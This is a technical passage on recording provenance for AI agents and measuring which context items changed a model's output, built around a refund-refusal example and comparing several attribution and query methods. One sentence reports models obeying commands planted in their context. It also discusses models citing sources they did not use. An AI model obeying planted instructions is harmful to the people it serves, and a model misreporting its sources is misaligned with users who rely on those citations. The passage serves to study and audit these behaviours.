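Suppose the refund program loads the policy page, the help page and the note at the start, and the first model call requests both tools. In PROV-AGENT's terms, the graph has these nodes:

| PROV kind | Nodes | PROV-AGENT class |
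|---|---|---|
| Entity | M, P, F, N, D, A and the carrier's page K | DomainData |
| Entity | The full context of each model call | Prompt |
| Entity | The request to the day counter, the request to the account check, and the refusal | ResponseData |
| Activity | The earlier call that wrote N, the first call on 5 June, and the final call | AIModelInvocation |
| Activity | The day-counter call and the account-check call | AgentTool |
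| Agent | The refund program | AIAgent |

The shop, the carrier and the customer are Agents too, but need no special class. The main links, with Wang and colleagues' types and origins, are these:

| Link | Type | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| The earlier call used K and generated N | Use, Generate | Logged, if the shop captured that session |
| N derives from K | Derive | Inferred by comparing the two texts |
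| M triggered the first call | Trigger | Logged, because every new message starts a run |
| The first call used M, P, F and N, and generated both requests | Use, Generate | Logged |
| The first date in the day-counter request derives from N | Derive | Inferred from the matching date |
| The day counter used its request and generated D | Use, Generate | Logged |
| The account check used its request and the database rows, and generated A | Use, Generate | Logged |
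| The final call used M, P, F, N, D and A, and generated the refusal | Use, Generate | Logged |
| The final call depended on D | Depend-on | Inferred, but only after a test |
| P supports "the limit is 30 days" | Support | Inferred by a judge |
| D supports "34 days have passed" | Support | Inferred by a judge |
| The refusal cites P | Support | Declared by the model |

The judge's Support links take up two rows because each link joins only two nodes, and neither P nor D is enough for the refusal on its own. Splitting the refusal into two claims lets P and D each support one claim independently. A reader or a program can then compare 34 with 30.

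The day counter computes D exactly from two dates, so listing Derive links as inferred or declared, as Wang and colleagues do, is too cautious here.

The logged links lead from the refusal back to all six items in the context, including the account check. To narrow down which items affected the refusal, the shop could replace 34 with 24 in the final context and run the call again. It would need the full text of the context, the model version and the settings. With only the IDs of the six items, it could draw every Use link in the table but couldn't rerun the call.

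## How is a question answered from the record, and how fast?

Once the shop has stored the refusal as a graph, a program can find everything that might have contributed to it by following the links backwards. This is a *lineage query*. It needs no language model and works as follows:

1. Put the decision in a queue and mark it as seen.
2. Take the next node from the queue. If it is an Entity, look up the Activity that generated it. If it is an Activity, look up the Entities it used.
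3. Mark every newly found node as seen and add it to the queue. Skip nodes that already have a mark.
4. If an Entity has no generating Activity, put it on the list of external sources.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the queue is empty.

To keep the refund example small, leave out the Prompt nodes, which only repeat the items in each context, and treat the database rows behind the account check as one node. The graph then has 16 nodes, joined by 20 used and wasGeneratedBy links. The search finds them in this order:

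| Round | New nodes | External sources among them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The refusal | None |
| 1 | The final model call | None |
| 2 | M, P, F, N, D and A | M, P and F |
| 3 | The earlier call that wrote N, the day-counter call, the account-check call | None |
| 4 | The carrier's page K, the two tool requests, the database rows | K and the database rows |
| 5 | The first model call on 5 June | None |

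The first model call used M, P, F and N, which already have marks, so the search ends there.

Without the marks, the program would search a node again for every path that leads to it. If each step of a process produces two results and the next step uses both, 30 steps create about 90 nodes but more than a billion paths (2³⁰). With the marks, the search takes time proportional to V + E, where V is the number of nodes it reaches and E is the number of links it follows. The size of the rest of the database hardly affects this time, as long as an index lets the program look up a node's links directly.

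Step 4 depends on a complete record. If the shop hadn't saved the session in which the agent wrote note N, the search would stop at N and wrongly list it as an external source. The program that loads outside data should therefore label that data as external, so that an Entity with neither this label nor a generating Activity shows up as a gap.

The refund query returns the entire graph, which is correct but not very helpful. This will often happen with agents, because each model call usually receives the results of all earlier steps. If a run has 200 model calls and each receives one result from every earlier call, the lineage of the last decision includes all 200 calls and the 19,900 links between them. The 3D-printing agent in Souza and colleagues' PROV-AGENT paper has a similar problem, because each layer's decision uses the previous one. Its graph has about 11 nodes per layer, so the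 complete lineage of the decision for layer 1,000 would contain about 11,000 nodes.

A narrower query follows only Derive links. It goes from the day count D to the request with the two dates, then to note N, then to the carrier's page K. An employee can read this answer in seconds. But Derive links from a model's output are inferred, so if the software missed one, the answer would be too short but still look complete.

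### Finding what an error affected

Suppose the carrier admits that its page showed the wrong delivery date. The shop then needs the opposite search, a *forward query*, which starts at K. For each Entity, the query looks up the Activities that used it, and for each Activity, the Entities it generated. PROV links point from later things to earlier ones, so the database needs a second index to follow them in reverse quickly.

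K leads to the earlier model call and from there to N. Both model calls on 5 June used N, and they generated the two tool requests and the refusal. The requests lead to D and A. The wrong date may therefore have affected N, both requests, D, A and the refusal.

The account check A is a false alarm, since the account is active whatever day the parcel arrived. A is on the list because the model requested it after reading a context that contained N. Following only Derive links would remove A, but it would also remove the refusal, because no Derive link joins D to the refusal. Someone would first have to test whether the refusal depended on D and add that link.

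The broad query is better for correcting past mistakes because an unnecessary check takes an employee a few minutes, while a missed refusal leaves a customer without the 80 euros.

### What counts as real time

An explanation arrives in real time if it is ready before the decision takes effect. For the refund agent, the deadline is the moment the refusal reaches the customer, and the shop can postpone it by holding the message. The waiting time has up to four parts:

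T = T(capture) + T(query) + T(influence test) + T(wording)

| Delay | What happens | When the shop can skip it |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | The record of an event reaches the database and becomes searchable | Never |
| Query | A program, sometimes with a model's help, finds the relevant nodes and links | Never |
| Influence test | A program runs the model again with an input changed or removed | When the question is only what the agent received |
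| Wording | A template or a model turns the result into sentences | When the reader can use the graph directly |

*HyProv* (Bountris, Thamsen and Leser, 2025) reports separate capture and query times for a system that records scientific workflows on a computer cluster. The system keeps a small graph of the tasks in memory and leaves the bulky logs and usage figures in their existing databases. In workflows of 10 tasks, half of all events reached the graph within 2 milliseconds. With 1,000 tasks, half reached it within 23 milliseconds, 95% within 131, and all within 174. Average query times ranged from 6 to 65 milliseconds with 10 tasks and from 116 to 125 with 1,000.

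The workflow was artificial and called no language models. The queries were also shallow. The first listed failed tasks, the second looked up processor and memory use, and the third searched the logs of tasks that directly followed a given task. The results suggest that capture can keep up with a running agent, but they don't show how long a deep lineage query would take.

Even a short capture delay can lead to a wrong answer. If the shop runs the lineage query as soon as the refusal appears, the record of the final model call may not have arrived yet, and the search would find nothing that led to the refusal. The program should wait for that record before starting the search.

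Capture also slows down the agent, though apparently not by much. *Agent-Warden* (2026) describes software that runs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, and records which processes an agent starts and which files they access. In its tests, this added 0.2% to 3.5% to the total running time. Such software could detect a program that a tool starts on its own, which a decorator on the tool would miss, but it would not show which items were in the model's context.

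Companies also run much larger lineage graphs. Meta's has billions of nodes, according to *CompProv Produces Machine Readable Graphs Encoding Microscopic Algebraic Provenance for Reproducible Computation* (2026). It reaches that size by leaving out everything below the level of a dataset, so it records that a process produced a table, but not how. A graph like that would show the shop that the refund program had used its notes, but not that the date came from note N.

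Some systems show provenance to the user as it arises. TrustGraph is a platform that answers questions from a graph, and its documentation, *Explainable AI*, describes a stream of events that the user sees before the answer. These show the concepts the software is searching for, then the entities it has found, and then the links it has selected. In *BrainPilot* (2026), research agents report what they produced after each subtask. A tool turns each report into a node and infers which nodes depend on which. A screen shows the graph growing while the agents work, so a user could step in before an error spreads. But the nodes are based on the agents' reports, so the graph can be up to date and still be wrong about what a step used. TrustGraph's events have a similar weakness because they include the model's own reasons for selecting each link.

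### Ready-made queries for a coding agent

Aryan and Ekaputra (2026), in *Semantic Provenance and Policy-Aware Explanations for Agentic Coding Systems*, timed queries on the record of an AI agent. Their system, SPEAR, runs a coding agent as an explicit flowchart, with steps such as running tests, analysing errors and applying a fix. It records every action as *triples*, which are statements made up of a subject, a link and an object. The researchers wrote query templates in advance, and a user only has to fill in the ID of a run or an action:

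| Question | What the template returns | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Why? | The run's actions in order, with their tools, times, outcomes and files | 12.7 ms |
| Why not? | Actions that a policy blocked, with the recorded reasons | 30.6 ms |
| What was the impact? | Other actions that used the same file | 12.9 ms |

The agent's task, repairing failing tests in a small Python project, took a median of 4 to 5.5 seconds depending on the settings. Even the slowest template took less than 1% of that time. The graphs were small, with 300 to about 2,000 triples, and everything ran on one workstation.

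SPEAR answers the "why" question with a chronology of the agent's actions, which Aryan and Ekaputra call a causal chain. It adds a wasInformedBy link from each action to the one immediately before it, so a link shows the order of two actions but not whether one influenced the other. In their sample trace, the agent runs some tests, and just over a minute later a policy blocks a shell command because the command would use the network. The trace links the command to the tests, although nothing in it shows that the command used their results. By the same rule, if the refund agent's account check ran right after the day counter, SPEAR would link the two, even though neither used the other's output.

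As published, the impact template has no condition on time and doesn't distinguish reading a file from changing it, so two actions that only read the same file would count as affecting each other. It also covers only one step. If an edit to one file led the agent to change a second file, the template would not find a test that read only the second.

The "why not" template is more convincing. When a policy blocks an action, the software can log the block and the reason, so answering doesn't require searching through possible repairs, as explaining a missing database row does. But the template covers only actions that the agent attempted. The refund agent never tried to pay, so the template would return nothing if an employee asked why it didn't.

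Aryan and Ekaputra's results so far are about speed. They plan to test whether the answers match what happened in a run, and whether developers find faults faster with those answers than with text logs.

### Letting a model write the query

Templates can only answer questions that a programmer anticipated. Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance*, describe the Flowcept agent that answers questions in ordinary language:

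1. As records arrive, the software updates a *schema*. This lists each kind of activity with the names and types of its inputs and outputs, plus a few example values.
2. When a user asks a question, the agent sends it to a language model along with the schema, some sample queries and written guidelines, such as which field to use for time ranges.
3. The model returns a query, written as program code.
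4. The agent runs the code on the recent records in memory and shows the user both the result and the code.

The model receives the schema instead of the raw records because a large run can produce gigabytes of records, far more than fits in its context. The schema grows only with the number of different activities and fields. In the researchers' tests, results stayed the same whether the workflow ran on one set of inputs or on 1,000. The records may also contain data that a company doesn't want to send to an outside model provider. The example values could still expose such data because they come from actual records. In the refund shop, one could be a customer's message.

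Souza and colleagues wrote 20 questions about an artificial mathematical workflow, each with a correct query. A model then scored the generated queries from 0 to 1. GPT-4, now an old model, had these average scores when GPT was also the judge:

| What the model received with the question | Average score |
|---|---|
| Its role, a description of the data format and output instructions | 0.06 |
| The same, with sample queries and the schema | 0.56 |
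| The same, with sample queries and guidelines but no schema | 0.92 |
| All of these, with example values | 0.97 |

Each model response took about 2 seconds, roughly a hundred times as long as one of SPEAR's templates.

The score of 0.97 is probably too high. When Claude judged the same model, the score was 0.91. More importantly, the researchers had revised the guidelines by hand on this workflow until they were satisfied with the results, and the guidelines raised the score most. The model made more errors on questions about data flow and the order of tasks, because it had to interpret graph-like relationships, which make up almost all of a lineage query. The researchers tested only recent records held in a table and left searches over many steps in the stored database for later work.

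They also tried the agent during a live chemistry calculation on ethanol. It answered most of the ten questions correctly, including which bond had the highest dissociation free energy. But when the user asked how many atoms the parent molecule had, the agent answered 81 instead of 9, because it had added up the atoms of the parent and all the fragments in the calculation. A chemist would notice this immediately, but an employee would find it much harder to spot an error in the list of sources behind a refund.

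Schema-based querying did less well in a newer test, *Workflow Cards* (2026), in which two open models, with about 30 and 120 billion parameters, answered 17 questions about a climate-forecasting workflow. They averaged about 0.45 with schema-based querying and about 0.87 with a summary of the run that software had prepared in advance. The same two models also judged the answers. The one human rater also scored the summary-based answers higher, but was less harsh on the schema-based ones than the models were. The two results don't contradict each other, because the models, questions and scoring differ from those in the Flowcept test, but they suggest that a high score on one workflow is weak evidence of a high score on another.

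A prepared summary is also a poor fit for a running agent. The *Workflow Cards* template requires an end time, so it describes a finished run. It combines the records of individual tasks into totals, so someone asking about one date in one note would still need to query the individual records.

### Wrong answers that look right

Much larger tests have measured whether models can write graph queries, though not for provenance in particular. Most use Cypher, a common query language for graph databases that suits lineage questions. In *ProvCards* (2026), for example, a Cypher query returns the part of the provenance graph that shows what happened to a weather dataset before a program checked it for outliers.

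*CypherGuard* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used 2,348 questions about seven graphs on subjects such as films, companies and flight accidents. Given only the question and the database schema, GPT-5.4 mini wrote queries that ran without an error 93.5% of the time but returned the right answer only 63.4% of the time. So for about 30% of the questions, the query ran but the result was wrong.

One of their examples is the question of how many countries have diplomatic relations with Germany. The graph stores each relation twice, once in each direction, so a query that ignores direction counts every country twice. As with the 81 atoms, the user gets a wrong number with no warning.

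Chen and colleagues' software gives the model a list of rules based on earlier mistakes, corrects links that don't fit the schema, and has the model rewrite queries that fail or return nothing. This raised accuracy to 88.5%, or 94.7% with the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most of the remaining errors were queries that ran but returned the wrong rows, which the software cannot reliably detect. On a second set of 1,003 questions, the same two models reached only 56.3% and 62.5%.

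Larger models make such mistakes too. In *Achieving Precise Text-To-Cypher Via Grounded Knowledge Graph Data Generation*, Cazzaro, Lennon and Quattoni (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on four benchmarks with 19 graphs. Both models, which now have stronger successors, averaged about 78.5%, even with credit for partly correct answers. Averages by benchmark ranged from 63% to 89%. Lineage queries usually involve several nodes, and small models that the researchers trained made errors in 20% of queries with one node and 40% of queries with five.

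The software around the model also matters. In *SPARQL-LLM in the TEXT2SPARQL 2026 Challenge*, Smeros, Emonet and colleagues (2026) report on a contest between eight systems that write queries in SPARQL, the language of SPEAR's templates. Their system won, with up to 59% higher accuracy than the runner-up.

Following a link in the wrong direction is a common mistake, and it would do particular harm in a provenance graph. If an employee asks where note N came from, the correct query leads to the carrier's page, but a reversed one leads to the tool requests, the day count and the refusal, which all came after N. The reversed query's result isn't empty, so it wouldn't trigger a rewrite. A schema check wouldn't catch a reversed wasDerivedFrom link, because these links have an Entity at both ends.

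The shop can avoid most of these errors by writing the lineage and forward queries once, as ordinary code. A model would then only choose between them and fill in the ID. The screen could show its choice in plain words, such as "sources of note N", so the employee would see if it chose wrongly.

For less predictable questions, the shop could show which records produced the answer. A query over the provenance graph is a database query, so software can often compute the answer's provenance exactly. *GraphRAGProv* (2026) describes a system that does this with how-provenance, listing the statements in the graph that contributed to an answer and linking them to the original text. A similar list for the 81 atoms would have included the fragments and shown the user what had gone wrong.

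If the shop's graph performed like HyProv's or SPEAR's, a ready-made query could show in well under half a second what the refund agent had received. A query written by a model would take a few seconds. To find out which of those inputs affected the refusal, the program would have to run the refund model again at least once, and usually more.

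## Which of the inputs a model read changed its output?

The shop can test whether an item affected the refusal by removing the item from the final context and rerunning the model call with everything else unchanged. Researchers call this *ablation*.

A language model gives a probability to every possible next word, and so to every possible answer. Removing an item can shift these probabilities even if the answer stays the same. Influence is therefore easiest to define as the difference between two probability distributions. If R is the set of items in the context, r is one of them and y is a possible output, then

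Influence(r) = Σ p(y | R) · log [ p(y | R) / p(y | R without r) ]

where the sum runs over all possible outputs. This quantity is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. It is zero if removing r leaves every probability unchanged. Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, use it as their definition of a document's influence on an answer. It becomes infinite if the removal makes a previously possible output impossible, so *Attributing Response to Context* (2025) uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead, a symmetric relative that always stays finite.

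Suppose the shop measures how likely the refund model is to refuse with different pages in its context. These probabilities are invented, and the other four items stay in place throughout:

| Removed | Probability of refusal | Fall | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.95 | – | 0 |
| Policy page P | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.0009 |
| Help page F | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.003 |
| Both P and F | 0.20 | 0.75 | 1.34 |

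The table groups all possible messages into two decisions, refuse and pay. Most published methods instead measure the probability of the exact response the model gave. That probability is easier to compute, but a drop in it may only mean that the model would have worded its refusal differently.

### Removing one item at a time

The simplest test is *leave-one-out*, which removes each item in turn and puts it back before removing the next. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) defines an item's score as the fall in the log-probability of the original response when that item is removed. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) uses the difference in probability instead, as in the table's third column. Both methods need k + 1 runs for k items, one with the full context and one for each removal.

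By this test, neither page had much influence on the refusal, because removing only one leaves the 30-day limit in the context. Together, the two pages account for most of the refusal.

When two items are both necessary, leave-one-out overstates their combined effect. Suppose the model refuses with probability 0.95 if it has both a limit and a day count, and with probability 0.20 if either or both are missing. Each item then gets a score of 0.75. The scores add up to 1.50, twice the effect of removing both.

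Removing an item is also different from changing it. If the shop deletes the day count D, the model may work out the 34 days from the dates in its context and refuse anyway. If the shop changes 34 to 24, the model may well pay. The deletion tests whether the model needed D, while the change tests whether the model relied on D when it was available.

Deleting note N from the final call has a different limitation, because the call still contains D, which the agent obtained from the date in N. Finding N's full influence would also require rerunning the earlier steps without N.

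### Sharing out the credit

*Shapley values*, which come from game theory, handle overlapping items better. The idea is to start with none of the items, add them one by one, and record how much each one changes the result when it arrives. The Shapley value is the average over every possible order. With two pages there are only two orders:

| Order | Change when P arrives | Change when F arrives |
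|---|---|---|
| P first | 0.20 to 0.93 = 0.73 | 0.93 to 0.95 = 0.02 |
| F first | 0.94 to 0.95 = 0.01 | 0.20 to 0.94 = 0.74 |
| Average | 0.37 | 0.38 |

The values always add up to the total effect, here 0.75. For k items, the formula is

φ(r) = Σ [ |S|! · (k − |S| − 1)! / k! ] · [ v(S with r) − v(S) ]

where S runs over all sets of the other items, |S| is the number of items in S, and v(S) is the probability of refusal with only those items.

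Leave-one-out and Shapley values have different uses. Leave-one-out correctly shows the shop that taking down the help page would change almost nothing. If the 30-day limit turns out to be wrong, Shapley values can help an employee identify both pages that need correcting. However, they don't predict the effect of any single change. Deleting P would lower the probability of refusal by only 0.01, even though its Shapley value is 0.37.

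The shop should remove both pages together to find out whether the refusal depended on the limit at all. This takes one extra run and gives the most informative number in the example. Knowing which items to group is hard in general, but anyone who read these two pages would see that they overlap.

A low Shapley value can also mislead. If ten pages contained the same limit and worked equally well, each would get 0.075, and a program that ignored values below 0.1 would miss all ten.

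The main obstacle is the amount of computation, because exact Shapley values require a result for every possible set of items: 64 sets for six items, 1,024 for ten and over a million for twenty. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) therefore limits the exact calculation to small numbers of documents. It also warns that one step of its method unrealistically assumes independent documents, since documents retrieved for the same question tend to overlap.

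### Fitting a line to random removals

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, avoid testing every combination by fitting a simple statistical model to a small sample of them:

1. Split the context into sources, usually sentences.
2. Remove each source with probability 1/2, and compute how likely the language model would be to write its original response from what is left. Do this 32 times with different random removals.
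3. Convert each probability p into log-odds, log [p / (1 − p)], because a straight line fits these better than probabilities, which can't go below 0 or above 1.
4. Fit the line: log-odds = b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …, where vᵢ is 1 if source i was present and 0 if it was not. The fitting method, LASSO, sets most of the weights to zero.
5. Use each weight wᵢ as the influence score of source i.

In one example, 32 removals were enough for a context of 98 sentences. So few were enough because a typical statement depends on only a few sources. The number of removals needed grows in proportion to the number of sources that matter, but only slowly with the total number of sources.

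ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and text similarity in tests on two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. When a model obeyed a command planted in its context, ContextCite ranked that command as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

It handles overlapping sources less well. A line fitted to the four refund probabilities, without LASSO's penalty, gives P a weight of about 2.1 and F a weight of about 2.2, so it does detect both pages. But a straight line can't represent "either page is enough", so it predicts a refusal probability of 0.39 with neither page (the true figure is 0.20) and 0.84 with P alone (the true figure is 0.93).

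With more copies, the method could miss the limit. If ten pages contained it, each random removal would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of deleting all ten, and the chance that any of 32 removals did so would be about 3%. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect their method to work poorly in such cases. They suggest setting aside a few removals to check whether the line predicts their results correctly.

Removing sentences can also change the meaning of those that remain. In one of their examples, a text mentions John, then Charlie, and then says "He sometimes visits San Francisco". If the program deletes the sentence about Charlie, "He" refers to John instead.

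Earlier text in the response can also hide an input's influence. Suppose a model reads that someone was born in 1990 and writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." Testing only the second sentence may find no source, because the model can get the age from the first. Similarly, if the refund agent's message mentions a 30-day limit and then says the request is late, testing only the second statement could miss both pages.

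### Making the test cheaper

ContextCite costs about 32 times as much as the original response, which is a lot for an 80-euro refund. Several groups have found shortcuts.

Liu and colleagues speed up leave-one-out in three ways. The first is *caching*. Two contexts that begin with the same text need the same calculations up to the point where they differ, so the program can store and reuse the results. In theory this saves half the work, and in their tests it made the method 1.6 times faster. The second is to test whole paragraphs first, then test sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered. The third is to compute the scores with a smaller model from the same family. Scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model correlated at 0.94 with those from a 70-billion-parameter one, and scores from a 1-billion-parameter model correlated at 0.88.

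Combined, these shortcuts made the method more than 300 times faster, and about 30 times faster than generating the response. But the result still approximates leave-one-out, so even a perfect approximation would again find almost no influence for P or F. Testing larger groups first could help by chance if P and F were in the same group, because removing that group would show the full 0.75.

*Gradients* can be computed without removing any inputs. A gradient measures how much the output would change if the numbers that represent an input changed very slightly. Computing it takes one backward pass through the model, which is slower than an ordinary forward pass. It can also be misleading, because a tiny change may affect the output very differently from deleting a page.

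*Attention weights* take even less extra computation, since the model calculates them anyway. They determine how much information from each earlier word is used in the current calculation. A model has many sets of these weights, produced by components called attention heads. Averaging them gives good results for some models and poor ones for others, so Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, learn which heads are reliable. In their example, a model answers a question about a kicker's shortest field goal. One head gives high weights to the three distances, 27, 21 and 25 yards, while two others focus on seemingly unrelated words.

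AT2 learns a coefficient for each attention head from random removals on 2,000 examples. This takes about 64,000 forward passes, but only once per model. After that, scoring a new response takes less than half the time of one forward pass, and the scores are about as accurate as those from fitting a new linear model with at least 32 removals.

*Jevidence* (Cheng, Geuter and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to models that choose from a fixed list of answers without writing any text. Such a model could decide whether to refuse or pay. The software learns from leave-one-out scores, then ranks the parts of the context in the same pass that produces the decision, which adds only 2% to 7% to the running time. On the same models, leave-one-out took 33 to 36 times as long, and ContextCite with 128 removals 68 to 88 times as long.

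Jevidence also outperformed leave-one-out on 20 of 24 models at finding the passages that people had marked as evidence. This test measures support rather than influence, and Cheng and colleagues say that support is what they want to find. Their method often found the right evidence even when the model had chosen the wrong answer. When they put a wrong answer into the question, Jevidence's results hardly changed, while those of leave-one-out became much worse. This stability would be welcome to an employee who wants to check a decision. But the ranking is less convincing as an explanation of why the model made that decision, because it can stay the same when the decision and its causes change.

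| Method | Cost for one response | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | k + 1 passes | Probabilities, or many repeated runs |
| Exact Shapley values | 2ᵏ passes | The same |
| ContextCite | 32 or more passes | Probabilities |
| Gradients | At least one backward pass | The model itself |
| AT2 | Less than half a forward pass, after training | The model itself |
| Jevidence | 2% to 7% extra time, after training | The model itself |

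A team that uses a commercial model through an online service usually has no access to gradients or attention weights, and it may not get probabilities either. It could use a small open model as a stand-in, as Liu and colleagues do, but their results come from models of the same family, so they don't show how well a stand-in from another company would work.

In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) present an algorithm that estimates the leave-one-out result for every word piece in a prompt. The number of model evaluations it needs does not depend on the prompt's length. It grows in proportion to √log(1/ε) / ε, where ε is the permitted error, so halving the error slightly more than doubles the number of evaluations. They also prove that no algorithm with the same kind of access can use fundamentally fewer evaluations.

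The proof assumes that the effects of combining many partial removals shrink quickly. Measurements on a small Llama model fit this assumption. The saving matters for prompts with thousands of pieces, but the refund context has six items, and removing them one by one takes little compute.

### When the model already knows

The model may also have learned the 30-day limit in training, and no ablation can remove that knowledge. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) tested how this affects influence scores. They trained three open models on a collection of cybersecurity texts, then gave them questions with six passages each, three from that collection and three from texts not used in this training.

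After the training, the scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and a third removal method, TracLLM, shifted down. The researchers then used the scores to predict whether a passage's content was already in the model. The best method was right for 52% of passages, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Trinh and colleagues count a low score for a passage that supports the answer as a failure. Whether it is one depends on what the score is meant to measure. If it measures influence on the output, a low score is correct when removing the passage changes nothing. The problem is that a low score alone doesn't show whether the passage is irrelevant, another passage contains the same information, or the model had already learned it in training.

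The same researchers measured how well each method's scores predict the effect of random removals. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the scores put the removals in exactly the right order of effect:

| Method | Rank correlation, across three models and three datasets |
|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.77 to 0.97 |
| AttriBoT | 0.75 to 0.94 |
| TracLLM | 0.64 to 0.82 |
| TokenShapley | 0.11 to 0.56 |

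ContextCite has an advantage here because it learns from random removals, which the test also uses. TokenShapley's figures are low for a similar reason, because it computes its scores from the model's internal representations rather than from the probability of the response.

A simpler comparison may work better for telling whether an answer came from the context at all, rather than from training. *Cited but Unused* (2026) compares the model's probabilities with and without the context at the exact word in dispute. This scored an average of 0.79 across six models, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The same comparison over a whole sentence scored 0.67 to 0.70, and methods that remove one passage at a time scored 0.59 to 0.67.

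Which words are measured seems to matter more than which formula is used. Most words in the refund message would be equally likely with or without the two pages, so an average over the whole message would hide a large change in the probability of "30". Comparing that probability with and without both pages takes only two passes through the model, but it can't show which page the number came from.

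### Cited sources and influential sources

Ablation lets researchers compare the sources a model cites with those that changed its answer. Faizan and Alharthi built ProvenAI to make this comparison. They had Qwen2.5, a small model with 3 billion parameters, answer 7,405 questions from HotpotQA, a test in which most questions require facts from two Wikipedia articles. The model received ten documents for each question and could cite two of them.

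The model answered 53.5% of the questions correctly. Its citation fidelity, meaning the overlap between the titles it cited and the titles marked as supporting in HotpotQA, averaged 71.6%. The model therefore often cited the right articles but still gave the wrong answer. Citation fidelity compares only titles, so it doesn't test whether the cited text supports the claim or whether removing that text would change the output.

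Faizan and Alharthi turned ablation off for this full run because eleven passes per question would have cost roughly ten times as much. They consequently have no influence results for the 7,405 questions. Their claim of a "citation-influence gap" comes from one worked case, which asks whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model correctly answered that both were American and cited the two right articles. When the researchers removed each of the ten documents in turn, they got these labels:

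| | Influential | Weak influence |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | 1 | 1 |
| Not cited | 7 | 1 |

ProvenAI's method largely fixes how many documents count as influential, so finding seven uncited but influential documents is less striking than it seems. The method calls a document influential if its score is at least the median of the ten scores or a fixed minimum, whichever is higher. Unless the minimum is higher, at least half of the documents will pass, however small their influence. If all ten scores differ, exactly five will pass. The model can cite only two documents, so at least three of those five would be uncited even if the citations were perfect.

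In this case eight passed, which is possible under the median rule only if several scores were tied at the median. The average score was 0.97 out of 1, so even the two "weak" documents must have averaged about 0.85 or more. One of them was a cited article, which ProvenAI labels a "hallucinated citation", although removing it changed the output almost as much as removing any other document.

When every removal changes nearly everything, the scores may show only that the model's wording is fragile. ProvenAI had no access to probabilities, so it compares the texts:

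φ = 0.8 · Δa + 0.2 · Δc

Here Δa is the share of words that differ between the old and new answers, and Δc is the share of citations that differ. "Yes" and "Both were American" have no words in common, so Δa would be 1 even though the answer is the same. A useful control would be to replace a document with irrelevant text of the same length and see how much the wording changes.

This measure can also miss changes in the model's probabilities. Faizan and Alharthi prove that if the model always picks its most likely word and is confident about it, a changed answer means that the probabilities changed substantially. But the probabilities can also shift without changing the answer. In their example, the probability of the top word falls from 0.9 to 0.6 and that of its rival rises from 0.1 to 0.4. The model still picks the same word, so Δa is 0, while the KL divergence is about 0.23 (the paper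 gives 0.092, which doesn't match the formula). Similarly, if removing a page lowered the refund model's probability of refusal from 0.95 to 0.55, the decision would stay the same and the measure could miss the change.

This case is weak evidence for the gap. Wallat and colleagues' test with planted words is better evidence, but their 57% figure applied to only one condition of the test. *The Deterministic Horizon* wrongly extends that figure to "up to 57% of citations" in current systems.

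Training a search agent to give correct answers doesn't necessarily improve its citations. Khan and Bhuyan tested three agents trained with rewards for correct answers. Two of them, Search-R1 and ReSearch, cited passages after the fact between 1.6 percentage points less often and 4.3 points more often than the models they started from, depending on the set of questions. These differences could all be due to chance, and the third agent showed no clear change either. This is unsurprising, because none of the rewards depended on whether a cited passage had produced the sentence it was cited for.

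### Text similarity as a substitute

Some systems rank sources by influence without removing anything. Anbalagan, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Visible Reasoning*, convert each tool result, each of the model's intermediate texts and the final answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents meaning. They then compute four signals from these embeddings and from the structure of the trace:

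| Signal | Definition | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer similarity | How close the tool result is in meaning to the answer | 0.40 |
| Average relevancy | Its average similarity to the model's reasoning steps above it in the trace | 0.30 |
| Persistence | The share of those steps with a similarity above 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Structural proximity | 1 / (1 + n), where n is the number of those steps | 0.10 |

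The weighted sum is the source's score. If a source has no such reasoning steps, the second and third signals don't apply, and the weights become 0.80 for similarity to the answer and 0.20 for proximity. In a career-advice example, a social media profile had a similarity of 0.68 and the maximum proximity of 1, which gives 0.8 × 0.68 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.74. The 0.20 from proximity would be the same for any source in that position, whatever its content.

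Anbalagan and colleagues explicitly deny that the scores are causal. A score of 0.70 means a close match in meaning and doesn't mean that the source contributed 70% of the answer. They do argue that the ranking reflects what the answer depended on, and they tested this by removing tools. In three scenarios with made-up data, they removed the top-ranked tool, then separately the bottom-ranked one, and measured how similar the new answer was to the original:

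| Scenario | Similarity without the top tool | Similarity without the bottom tool |
|---|---|---|
| Career advice | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Investment | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Travel | 0.75 | 0.89 |

In all three comparisons, removing the top-ranked tool changed the answer more than removing the bottom-ranked one. But a random ranking would pass all three one time in eight, and the test leaves out every tool ranked in between. It also measures the change in the answer with embeddings, so it favours sources whose wording appears in the answer.

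The size of a score is even less informative than its rank. The top and bottom tools scored 0.74 and 0.37 in the career scenario, and 0.70 and 0.66 in the investment scenario. Yet in both, removing the top tool changed the answer about three times as much as removing the bottom one.

In the refund case, this method would probably rank the policy page and the help page highly, because both resemble a message about a 30-day limit. The day count is just "34", which barely resembles the message, although changing it would probably reverse the decision.

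The more convincing part of the system is a button that excludes a source and runs the agent again. Without the social media profile, the agent changed its career recommendation from policy analyst to data scientist. This is an ablation, and a user can understand the result without knowing about embeddings.

### Paying for reruns and allowing for chance

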